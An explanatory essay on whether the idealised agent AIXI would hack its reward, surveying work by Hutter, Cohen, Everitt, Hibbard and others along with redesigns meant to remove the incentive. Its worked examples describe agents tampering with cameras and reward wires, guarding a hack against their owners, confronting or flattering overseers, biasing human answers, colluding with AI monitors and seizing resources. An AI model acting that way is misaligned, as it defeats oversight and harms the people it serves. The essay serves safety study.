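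AIXI might also underestimate the danger from the start. Suppose it gives equal probability to the risky and safe environments just described. Over 1,000 cycles, it expects a reward of 432 from hacking in the risky environment and 1,000 in the safe one. The average is 716, which is more than the 600 from honest work, so it hacks. If the environment is risky, its expected reward is then 432 instead of 600. It would have to be more than 70 percent sure that the hack was dangerous to choose honest work. A robot might become that sure by watching other robots break down or by hearing warnings from its teachers, but it would have to conclude that the same thing would happen to its own rewards.

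### Whether the missing probability really means death

The missing probability may have nothing to do with death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that they know of no strong arguments that this probability tends to match an agent's chance of dying. A program might stop producing output because it is a poor predictor stuck in an endless calculation, even while the robot's battery is full and nothing threatens it.

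They consider it just as natural to read the missing probability as ignorance about what happens after a program stops. On this reading, the agent has a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one, and needs a rule for choosing under that uncertainty. One pessimistic rule assumes that whatever the program leaves open will turn out as badly as possible.

If the lowest possible reward is 0, the pessimistic rule gives the same values as the death interpretation, because the worst future is one with no further reward. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the pessimistic agent expects a reward of −1 forever from the missing probability, while an agent that treats it as death expects 0. The pessimistic agent therefore has no reason to seek out the missing probability. The suicidal behaviour that Martin and colleagues found thus depends on interpreting missing probability as death.

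The two readings can also differ on a risky gain. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by a half in the first cycle, a quarter in the second, and so on.

| How the agent values an ending | Always the safe action | Always the perilous action |
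|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the lowest possible reward of 1 | 1 | 4/3 |

In this environment, an agent that treats an ending as death chooses the safe action, while a pessimistic agent chooses the dangerous one because even the worst future gives a reward of 1 per cycle. If the dangerous action were a reward hack, the danger would deter only the first agent.

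Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and point out that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. They mention an older proposal of Solomonoff's, which is roughly to ignore the programs that stop and rescale the probabilities of the others to add up to 1. That would remove the missing probability, but not the possibility of death. AIXI would still have hypotheses in which a robot with a flat battery receives a blank image and a reward of 0 forever. Hutter's argument could rest on these instead, if AIXI had enough evidence to take them seriously.

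### Whether an agent that had hacked its reward would be harmless

If AIXI did hack its reward, it might stop doing anything. This idea is known as the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of *The Big Lebowski*. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* credits it to a tongue-in-cheek tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who suggested that a superintelligent AI wouldn't take on any task harder than hacking its reward function.

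*The Lebowski Theorem* sets out a serious version of the theorem, in which a very capable AI is most likely to go wrong by hacking its reward without causing a catastrophe. An AI that could kill everyone to make more paperclips could more easily bribe somebody to change its code, or beam gamma rays at its own memory to maximize its score. Majha and colleagues' simulated agent behaved roughly this way after it reached the blue tile.

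Nothing in that grid could take the reward away, but a robot's owners would have good reason to repair its reward channel or switch the robot off. In the first table above, lowering the chance of death from 0.001 to 0.0001 per cycle raises the expected total from 632 to 952. A robot with a hacked reward could gain those 320 points by guarding the hack, and guarding would not reduce its reward, since it would receive 1 per cycle whatever it did. It would therefore prefer whichever of two actions was even slightly less risky. Under Ring and Orseau's assumptions, the agent ranks plans exactly as a survival agent would.

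An agent could protect its hack without violence. A weak robot might do best to keep clearing tables so that nobody thought to check its reward channel. A stronger one might confront its owners. Suppose confrontation has a 20 percent chance of getting the robot destroyed immediately, and otherwise removes all danger. Its expected total reward is then 800, which is better than the 632 it would expect from living quietly with a risk of 0.001, but worse than the 952 it would expect with a risk of 0.0001. So an agent would have more reason to confront its owners if they were likely to catch it and it could expect to win.

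Hutter's argument makes it harder to believe that the agent would be harmless. If AIXI cares enough about its distant future for the risk of death to deter it from hacking, it also cares enough to protect a hack that it has made safe for itself. Hutter is less reassuring in his more recent work, where he and Wyeth write that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they gave it.

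An agent might be harmless after hacking its reward if its aim were easy to satisfy and ended with the task. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes training AI models to have such an aim, in the hope that any reward hacking would come from it and not from more dangerous motives. The model would want a high score on its current task as an end in itself, which wouldn't require it to reason about long-term power. The developer would define the score as a function of the model's output, so there would be no stored number for the model to seize and defend. AIXI, by contrast, adds up rewards to the end of its horizon, and in a robot those rewards would be stored in a physical memory that somebody else could reset.

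## What AIXI would learn about the source of its reward

A robot can weigh the risks of a hack only if it suspects that the hack exists. The calculations about death and horizons assumed that it does, but AIXI starts with no knowledge of cameras, wires or owners. It would have to learn from its percepts that the number on its reward channel can fail to match the work that the designers meant it to measure. Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI would probably not hack its reward, but he later co-wrote an argument that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover this possible mismatch by experiment and then exploit it.

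### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that, like AIXI, learns about its goal from what it observes. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, explained the argument step by step in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

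His example is a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. This removes the problem of choosing a good reward rule, so whatever goes wrong in the example isn't task gaming.

The designers still have to get the number to the agent. They point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and a wire carries the result to the agent as its reward. The podcast's hosts asked why the designers couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that he had seen no convincing way to turn that instruction into a program that chooses actions to carry it out, although he didn't think it impossible. Economic statistics would be a worse measure than the box, and they too would have to reach the agent through some physical channel.

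Once the agent has a long record of rewards, at least two hypotheses explain it. The box hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the box displays, and the camera hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses give the right reward for every past cycle.

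More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because both hypotheses predict it correctly. After a million cycles, the ratio between their weights is the same as at the start. The soda-can robot had the same difficulty telling whether its reward came from cans or from the ticks of a counter.

The agent could distinguish between the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.4.

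| Situation | Box hypothesis predicts | Camera hypothesis predicts | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of the box | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Paper in front of the camera | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The box hypothesis is now false, and no version of this experiment could have favoured it. The reward reaches the agent through the camera, so it could never differ from what the camera recorded. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that if people send a large reward to show that something in the world satisfied them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

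The experiment with the paper doesn't distinguish the hypothesis that the reward equals the number the camera sees from a third hypothesis, that it equals the number on the wire. The agent could test the third hypothesis by feeding its own signal into the wire. It could continue testing along the channel until it reached the last part it could alter, which is where Ring and Orseau placed their delusion box.

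AIXI might not need to plan an experiment to rule out the box hypothesis. The hypothesis would also fail if a visitor with a number on their shirt walked past the camera. Designers who rely on the agent never seeing such a case have to prevent accidents as well as the agent's own experiments.

### Six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
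2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for information that is worth more than it costs.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. Experiments are cheap.
5. The agent has enough options that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

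To support the assumption about forming hypotheses, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to guess early in each game what earns points, test the guess and then use what it learns. The assumption can fail for a narrow task, because an agent may do a single job well without reasoning about what it should be trying to achieve. AIXI considers every computable explanation of its rewards, so the assumption fits it about as well as it could fit any agent.

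AIXI also plans rationally by definition, but a rational agent doesn't always have reason to run a test. An agent that cared only about its next five rewards, and thought one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other, should not run one. Cohen lists rational planning as a separate assumption because he has designed an agent that violates it.

The assumption about bias fails for chess. A program that gives a reward for each win is far shorter than one that describes the Earth, a computer on it, a chess game on that computer and a reward that depends on the computer's memory. A rational chess player would spend no time on the second possibility. The difference shrinks for a robot that has to understand cameras and computers to do its job, because its hypotheses already include them and need only a few more bits to specify which number becomes the reward. For AIXI, the camera hypothesis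 could be the shorter one. If the camera's image is part of the observation, every successful program already has to compute that image and can get the reward directly from it.

Experiments that sacrifice little reward are also hard to find in chess, where the agent would have to send a message to the people watching through its choice of pawn moves. A short horizon makes experiments less worthwhile, because each one takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. Cohen otherwise expects this assumption to hold, since a brilliant agent can usually think of an experiment that sacrifices little reward.

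How much damage follows depends on whether the assumptions about control and about winning hold. The first fails if no sequence of actions leads to lasting control, as in tic-tac-toe. The second may not hold if the agent is only slightly more capable than the people who want to stop it, although Cohen thinks it is clearly true of a sufficiently advanced agent. A modest hack requires neither assumption, because a robot can tape a 1 over its camera for an afternoon without gaining lasting control or defeating anyone.

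In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter reach a much stronger conclusion, which needs all six assumptions. They argue that the agent would never stop trying to make it more likely that the camera sees a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans could all damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce the risk a little further. An agent already 99.9999 percent sure of its reward would still prefer to be 99.99999 percent sure, so it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. The conclusion also requires a long horizon, since an agent that counted only the next hour's rewards would have little use for a defence against asteroids.

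### When a test is worth its cost

AIXI's formula can be used to calculate when an unlikely hack is worth trying. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per cycle, and a certain action might fix the reward at 1 from then on. Trying the action takes one cycle and earns nothing during it. The program in which the hack works is 20 bits longer than the program in which it fails, so AIXI gives the hack a probability of about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million, of working.

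If the hack works, the robot gains 0.4 in every remaining cycle. With a horizon of *N* cycles, the test breaks even when

$$2^{-20}\times 0.4\times (N-1)=0.6$$

which gives a horizon of about 1.6 million cycles. Each further bit in the description of the hack doubles this figure. The last column of the table shows how long the horizon would be for a robot that acts ten times a second.

| Extra bits to describe the hack | Break-even horizon in cycles | Time at ten cycles per second |
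|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,500 | under 3 minutes |
| 20 | about 1.6 million | under 2 days |
| 30 | about 1.6 billion | about 5 years |
| 40 | about 1.6 trillion | about 5,200 years |

A horizon of two days is short for a household robot. An AIXI robot that planned over its whole working life would try hacks it considered almost certain to fail, as long as each attempt took this little time. It would do so even in an unhackable environment, where each attempt would waste a cycle and rule out one more false hypothesis. Its owners would occasionally see it fiddle with its equipment for no apparent reason.

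The form of the agent's horizon affects when it runs these tests. An agent with a fixed lifetime should run a worthwhile test as early as possible, because each cycle leaves less time to benefit from the result. Near the end of its life, it would stop testing. An agent with a constant discount factor γ has the same effective horizon at every age. It would try the one-in-a-million hack only if γ were above about 0.9999994. At a γ of 0.99, it would try only hacks with a probability above roughly 1.5 percent.

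The result changes if the test might destroy the robot, because a longer horizon then raises the possible loss at the same rate as the possible gain. However long its horizon, AIXI will refuse to test the one-in-a-million hack if it puts the chance of destruction above about one in 1.6 million. A long horizon therefore favours tests that AIXI can safely undo, such as holding up a sheet of paper, but not tests such as opening the casing with a screwdriver.

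The same limit applies to any permanent loss of reward. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per cycle, and AIXI knows nothing about an irreversible action. It assigns a probability of one in a million to the action fixing its reward at 1, and the same probability to the action fixing it at 0. The possible gain is 0.4 per cycle and the possible loss is 0.6, so AIXI does not take the action. If honest work yielded only 0.3, the possible gain would exceed the possible loss, and a long horizon would make the action worth trying. An agent is therefore more willing to take this kind of gamble when honest work yields less reward.

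### Objections and replies

One of the hosts of Hear This Idea suggested holding the paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that this reading doesn't count. The designers could press a button to mark such readings as false. Cohen replied that a slightly longer camera hypothesis would still fit the evidence: the reward equals what the camera sees unless the button is down. He thought enough such complications might make the agent ignore the camera hypothesis, and he wanted people to study whether this could work.

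The table above shows roughly how much complication this would take. Another 20 bits would multiply the break-even horizon by about a million, which would be worth having. But the designers can't add bits by repeating the demonstration, because one short exception for the button covers a thousand demonstrations as well as one. To add bits, they would need a thousand exceptions that no short rule could summarise.

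The hosts also asked whether an agent that could defend its camera against a comet might find it easier to change its own code. Cohen answered that the agent would still have to secure the machine, because otherwise somebody would notice and shut it down. Once it was almost sure of receiving the maximum reward forever, taking its own computer apart would be an unnecessary risk. The question was which hack the agent would choose, since it would control its reward either way.

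Another question was whether the two hypotheses matter, since any agent might seize power to protect its reward. Cohen agreed that an agent convinced of the box hypothesis might also seek power, but said it would use that power to make the world better, because only a better world would raise the number on the box. He gave the example of a person who types in how satisfied they are. If the agent believed its reward depended on the person's actual satisfaction, it might hold back from a takeover because the person might not be satisfied with one. It would not have that reason to hold back if it believed its reward depended on the typed number.

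Cohen doubted that the argument would apply to less advanced agents, because people would switch off an agent that did anything that looked bad. But people would stop only the hacks they recognised. Without taking over the world or doing anything that looked bad, a robot could slowly flatter its teacher into giving it higher marks.

Cohen expected that using other AI systems to watch the agent would fail if those guards also maximised reward. The advanced agent could offer to secure the guards' rewards along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse. He thought that two equally capable agents would reach a similar arrangement that left people out. If designers gave one agent the goal of thwarting the other, the balance would last only until one of them gained an advantage. These arguments seem right for a group of AIXIs that trust each other's offers. They are weaker for guards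 of a different design, or for guards that suspect the offer is a trick.

The last objection is Alex Turner's argument, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that agents trained with reward need not end up pursuing it. Turner limits this claim to training methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a model of the environment. Cohen replied that an agent that succeeds in one unfamiliar game after another has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do, and that it can interfere with that observation. The dispute doesn't matter for AIXI, because reward is its target by definition.

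### Starting weights that prevent exploration

The break-even horizons depend on AIXI's starting weights, which depend on the choice of universal machine. This choice does limited harm to pure prediction, because changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that it can affect AIXI badly. A predictor can correct its mistakes because it sees what happens next whatever it guessed, but AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it wrongly believes that an untried action would be disastrous, it may never take that action and so never discover its mistake.

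Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior". It begins with any policy that a computer could follow, for example clearing tables and never touching the camera. Leike and Hutter then define an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI would otherwise expect for as long as the agent keeps to the policy. After the first departure from it, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever. They call this going to hell. The new starting weights are

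$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ν is the environment with the hell in it, ξ is an ordinary universal mixture of environments and ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so ξ′ counts as a universal prior.

With an ε of 0.1, AIXI gives ν a probability of 91 percent and ξ a probability of 9 percent. These probabilities don't change while the agent follows the policy, because ν and ξ then predict the same percepts. If it departs from the policy, its expected average reward is at most 0.09, since it gets nothing in hell and at most 1 per cycle elsewhere, whereas it expects 0.6 if it keeps clearing tables. AIXI therefore keeps clearing tables as long as it expects an average reward of more than 0.1 from this. It would never hold up the sheet of paper, even in a world where doing so would earn it a reward of 1 per cycle for the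 rest of its life.

Leike and Hutter's proof also applies to bad policies. A computer could follow the policy of taping a 1 to the camera at the first opportunity and leaving it there, so some universal machine makes AIXI stick to that policy under the same condition. With another machine, doing nothing is almost the best policy. The definition of AIXI therefore guarantees neither hacking nor good behaviour until someone specifies the machine.

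A second construction, the "indifference prior", removes AIXI's preferences among actions when it takes a fixed number of actions and then stops. The prior is based on a machine where every program begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. All such strings have the same weight, so every sequence of actions has the same expected reward, and whether AIXI hacks its reward depends on how it breaks ties.

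Leike and Hutter call the universal machine behind the indifference prior unnatural, because its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime and the result fails if the agent lives longer. The dogmatic prior also looks contrived, since it singles out one policy and severely punishes any departure from it. But nobody has found a universal machine that is clearly the natural one, and Leike and Hutter know of no theorem that limits how much the choice can change AIXI's behaviour. Milder forms of dogmatism could also matter on ordinary machines. As the earlier figures show, a one-in-a-million chance of permanent loss is enough to stop AIXI from trying a hack with a one-in-a-million chance of success.

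Designers who wanted to use a dogmatic prior to make AIXI behave well would first have to write good behaviour down as a program. If they could do that, they could run the program and wouldn't need AIXI.

Leike and Hutter suggest that adding an extra exploration component to AIXI can alleviate the problem. This would help the agent discover what it can do, but would also make it try hacks that unmodified AIXI would not.

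### The reward wire and the processor

The hardware that delivers AIXI's reward is distinct from the hardware that chooses its actions. Some critics overlook this distinction when they object that AIXI can't represent itself as a physical thing, which seems to rule out its finding a hack in its own hardware.

An environment program can simulate the robot's arm, the camera, the wire and the memory cell from which the agent reads its reward, then output the number in that cell. "Holding a magnet against this cell raises the reward to 1" is therefore an ordinary hypothesis about the environment, like "pulling this lever opens the door". AIXI can learn how the magnet affects the reward without knowing that the cell belongs to the machine on which it runs.

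None of AIXI's hypotheses can contain AIXI itself. If an AIXI robot smashed its own processor, an environment program could describe the broken chip and still take AIXI's next action as input. *Embedded Agency* describes AIXI as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment. This leads to the anvil problem, the worry that an AIXI robot might drop an anvil on its own computer because it doesn't realise that its choices come from there.

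AIXI could learn some caution from experience. Designers could fit the robot with sensors that lower its reward when something strikes its body, as pain does for people. They could also interfere gently with its processor, so that it sees its arm make movements it didn't choose. AIXI can represent this as an environment that garbles its actions on their way to the arm, and it might infer that an anvil would garble them permanently. It can infer this only if it notices that the movements differ from its choices. If the interference also changes its record of those choices, the mistakes will look like its own decisions. It could still detect them by recomputing what it would have chosen from its past percepts.

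Pain sensors work through the reward channel, so a robot that fixed its reward at 1 would also block its pain signal. Just when it had the most to lose, it would no longer have the warning that had kept it away from anvils.

AIXI's inability to represent its own calculation doesn't stop it from hacking its reward, but could make it do so badly. Hutter's argument from death depends on AIXI foreseeing that tampering near its processor might end its life, and it may not foresee this if it can't represent the calculation running there. For the same reason, AIXI might build Cohen's fortress around the camera and leave the processor outside.

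### What the embeddedness theorems show

In their work on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter note that researchers usually assume, without proof, that AIXI-like agents fail when they treat their own actions as part of the world. They try to prove this for a variant called joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only its percepts, whereas joint AIXI uses a single universal distribution to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the same program must produce both.

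The negative result concerns a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 each cycle and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, because the program that copies the action is short and never makes a mistake. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis can also gain weight by predicting the agent's actions well, even if it predicts rewards badly. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions that no computer could generate, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the correct reward.

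In effect, this environment gives the agent a button that controls its own reward. An adversary selects the actions in the proof, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that joint AIXI would fail to discover even the easiest hack. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if joint AIXI rescales its probabilities to add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic environment, provided the interaction doesn't end. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

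Wyeth and Hutter don't discuss reward hacking, and their negative theorem doesn't apply to ordinary AIXI. It gives no reason to think that AIXI would overlook a hack in its reward wire, and it doesn't prove that AIXI would destroy itself with an anvil, a claim that still rests on an informal argument.

Other variants let the agent include itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter favour reflective AIXI, whose environment programs can consult a special oracle and so can contain agents as powerful as AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this idea to agents that form beliefs about a whole universe, including their own future actions. If the true universe is among their hypotheses, their predictions converge to the truth. Such an agent might learn that a blow to its processor would stop it from making further choices, a possibility AIXI cannot represent. It would still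 act to get reward, so this knowledge would also help it tamper with its reward channel without destroying itself.

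## Redesigned agents that have less reason to hack

AIXI would tamper with its reward channel because it maximises only the number on that channel. Some researchers have therefore changed what the agent maximises, so that a high reward is no longer the goal in itself. Others have kept the reward and tried to ensure that the agent would gain nothing by seizing it. Most of the resulting designs are as idealised as AIXI, and most still leave the agent something to manipulate, usually its evidence about what people want or the people themselves.

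### Judging the future by a present function

A utility agent predicts the outcome of each plan, scores each outcome with its utility function, and picks the plan with the highest score. For example, a robot might have to choose between spending the day tidying a house and entering a delusion box that fixes its reward at 1.

| Plan | Predicted reward | Predicted share of the house that is tidy |
|---|---|---|
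| Tidy the house | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Enter the delusion box | 1 | 0.2 |

A reward agent compares the rewards and enters the box. A utility agent whose function is the tidy share of the house compares the last column and starts tidying. Both agents predict the same outcomes, so learning more wouldn't change either choice. The utility agent scores the actual state of the house, so it has no reason to enter the box even if the house would look spotless from inside.

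*Embedded Agency*, a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, applies the same reasoning to the sealed box that issues rewards. If the agent's aim is to get high output from the box, it will try to break in. The designers could instead run the predicted outcome of each plan through the box. Because the box would still be intact when it scored the plan to break in, it would give that plan a low score. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that this one change removes the problem, while a reward agent works against one safeguard after another.

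A function that refers only to the agent's percepts can still be hacked, though. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had such a function instead of a reward signal, and it used the delusion box anyway. A function that also takes the agent's actions into account can do better, since the history records that the agent programmed the box. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and Hutter point out that a function of the whole history is enough in principle. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, the function can reward the agent only for as long as it follows that policy. For one of their small grids, it would reward a step up, a step to the right and then standing still. They concede that anyone who could write such a function would usually find it easier to program the policy directly.

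### Learning what to value

Few people could write down a utility function for making somebody happy. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent should learn it. The designers supply a pool of candidate functions and a rule that gives the probability of each candidate after any history of actions and observations. *value learners and wireheading* describes how the agent then chooses. It goes through every possible future history, and weights each one by how likely the action makes it and by the probabilities that the candidates would have at that point. In symbols, it picks the action *a* that maximises

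$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

where *h* is a future history and *u* a candidate function.

The example there is a drone that brings you a sandwich at work or at home. Suppose the drone considers both destinations equally likely to be right, and a delivery has a utility of 1 at the right place and 0 at the wrong one. Flying straight to either place then has an expected utility of 0.5. If asking you first lowers the utility by 0.1, asking and then flying to the right place has a utility of 0.9, so the drone asks. It has a reason to learn because the formula uses the probabilities it will have after your answer.

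The same feature can also give the drone a reason to bias the answer. Suppose asking carries no penalty, and the drone always reaches your home but reaches your workplace only 60 percent of the time. An honest question then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the drone can word the question so that you always reply "home", and its rule accepts the reply as good evidence, the expected value rises to 1. The drone will then deliver sandwiches to your home even when nobody is there, certain that you wanted them there. Armstrong (2015) calls this motivated value selection and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

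A better rule would ignore a reply that the drone had engineered, but Dewey's scheme leaves the designers to write that rule. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this will not be easy. An agent that learns what humans want must first identify the humans, and object recognition that is right most of the time may not be good enough. Even an agent that correctly locates value in people might prefer people who are easier to satisfy, and could give them a drug that makes them care only about taking the drug.

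### Utility calculated from a model of the world

Hibbard proposed an agent that first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. He uses his dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief. If he watches a film, he updates his model of a make-believe world, and his model of the dogs doesn't change.

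The designers can't know in advance how the agent's learned model will represent the world, so they have to write the utility function as a description for the agent to match to part of that model, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent learns its model during a training period, finds the part that fits the description, and only then acts on the function. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps looking.

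Hibbard worked through two small examples. In the simpler one, a switch keeps its position for four cycles and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the next position. It can watch the switch or use a delusion box to replace what it sees. If it watches, it guesses right three times out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average score of 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it has to guess at random, and its average falls to 0.5.

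The example shows that a utility agent may need to observe accurately to do well, but not that it would always do so. One observation after each random change is enough to guess the next three positions, so the agent could leave the box on for the other three cycles without losing or gaining anything. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe at all. He offers the examples as demonstrations, not as a proof about a broad class of agents.

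He proved that such an agent won't rewrite its own utility function if it discounts future utility at a constant rate, nothing in the environment can read or change its program, and it modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement. The agent scores each possible successor with its present utility function, so no successor with different aims can score higher than one that keeps maximising that function.

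None of this protects the people whose opinions go into the function. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes a dilemma for an agent that predicts how highly people would value each future. If the agent uses people's values as they change, it gains by changing the people. If it judges every future by their values at one fixed date, and its designers have arranged to move that date forward, it gains by cancelling the arrangement.

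Hibbard proposes using people's values as they develop, but giving a value of 0 to any action that makes people easier to please. The agent checks for this by comparing how people before and after the action would rate the same events. If they would have rated a week at 0.6 before the action and would rate the same week at 0.9 afterwards, the action has made them easier to please and gets a value of 0. The strictest version of the test would also penalise a robot for teaching its owner to enjoy chess. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the method would prevent future manipulation, and suggests estimating the probability that it would.

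### Treating reward as evidence

In 2016, Everitt and Hutter tried to combine the convenience of a reward signal with a utility agent's indifference to it. In their design, called value reinforcement learning, people still send rewards, but the agent uses them to learn an unknown utility function. They worked out the case of an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

The agent starts with a pool of utility functions and a probability *C*(*u*) for each. If it receives reward *r* in state *s*, it eliminates every function that gives *s* a utility other than *r* and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

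By itself, this does not make the agent behave differently from a reward agent. Every remaining utility function gives the state a utility of exactly *r*, so the agent's expected utility equals the reward. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that can keep the position neutral or lose the game, and can also set its sensor to report any reward. The agent considers two utility functions.

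| Utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

A neutral position is worth 0 under both functions. If the agent instead loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, it sees a reward of 1 in a lost position. That fits only the second function, which rewards losing, so the agent becomes certain that losing was the aim, even though it produced the evidence itself. The plan is therefore worth 1, and the agent chooses it.

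#### The constraint on actions

To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict which actions the agent may take. For each state that an action could lead to, the agent makes two predictions about the reward. One, *B*(*r* | *s*), is the probability that it will observe the reward *r*, given all it knows about its sensor. The other, *C*(*r* | *s*), is the probability that *r* is the state's true utility, given only its beliefs about the utility functions. The agent may take the action only if the two predictions agree:

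$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every } r \text{ and every } s \text{ that the action could lead to}$$

With an untampered sensor, the agent expects a lost position to bring a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. *B* and *C* agree on these probabilities, so the agent is allowed to lose. If the agent fixes the sensor at 1, *B* assigns a reward of 1 probability 1, while *C* still assigns it 1/3, so that action is forbidden. The designers only need to be able to query the two predictions. They don't have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor or find the sensor in the agent's internal representation of the world.

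According to the main theorem, the value of a permitted action is its expected utility under the agent's starting beliefs:

$$V(a)=\sum_u C(u)\sum_s B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

where *B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*. The reward no longer appears, so the agent has nothing to gain from changing it. The proof is short. Before acting, the agent can work out its average later belief in a function *u* by weighting each possible belief by the probability of the reward that would produce it. The constraint allows *C*(*r* | *s*) to replace *B*(*r* | *s*) as the weight, and Bayes' rule then makes the average equal to *C*(*u*), the belief it started with.

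In the chess example, losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The agent prefers the neutral position.

The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can't choose an action because it knows which way the evidence will shift its beliefs. Everitt and Hutter adapted this principle from Armstrong, and they illustrate it with a search for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't make you more confident that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

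#### The experiment and the gaps

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor could report the reward accurately, reverse its sign, or be stuck at −3 or at 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. Each agent could move directly to any state.

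The reward agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent first used two states in which its designers knew the sensor was honest to work out the probabilities of the ten functions. It then chose among its permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with an honest sensor. This confirms that the calculation works when the agent already has an accurate model of a very small world, but it gives little evidence about an agent that has to learn its model or that acts more than once.

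The constraint also depends on the two predictions agreeing whenever nobody has tampered with the sensor. Everitt and Hutter left open how to build a realistic agent for which this is true. The constraint can permit some tampering. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies it in a neutral position, where both predictions are 0 anyway, although the agent has no reason to jam the sensor.

Choosing the functions for the pool is a more awkward problem. One candidate could be "utility is whatever number the sensor reports". This function fits every reward, honest or forged, so no evidence could eliminate it, just as no experiment could refute Cohen's camera hypothesis. An agent that believed this function was correct would want to tamper with the sensor even if it had no need to forge evidence. Everitt and Hutter found that Hibbard's argument has the same weakness, because the sensor's condition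 is part of the state of the world. Both arguments work if every function ignores the sensor. If the sensor's condition can change a state's utility by at most 0.01, the agent can gain at most 0.01 by tampering.

The model also assumes that the people who give the reward always report the true utility of the state, so the theorem does not protect against an agent that flatters or threatens them.

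### Maximising the current reward function

Some agents have a reward function that changes over time, because their users update it or because the agents themselves can edit it. A standard agent counts the reward that the function will give at each future moment, whatever the function has become by then. Everitt and Hutter's later work on reward tampering examines a different rule, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for programs that can rewrite their own code. At cycle *k*, the agent scores all its simulated futures with the function it has at cycle *k*:

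$$\text{standard: }\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{current function: }\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Here *S*ₜ is the state of the world at cycle *t*, and Θₜ is the reward function in use at that time. In the earlier grid with one diamond and three rocks, a standard agent earned 4 per step by flipping the value of rocks and bringing everything to the goal area. The current function scores that result at −2, so the redesigned agent brings only the diamond.

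This raises a new difficulty when the current function is wrong. Everitt and Hutter describe a grid where the function initially rewards collecting rocks, but the designers want diamonds. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares. Its behavior depends on whether it takes into account that its later actions will follow a different function.

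| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Standard reward agent | Sets both values to +1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
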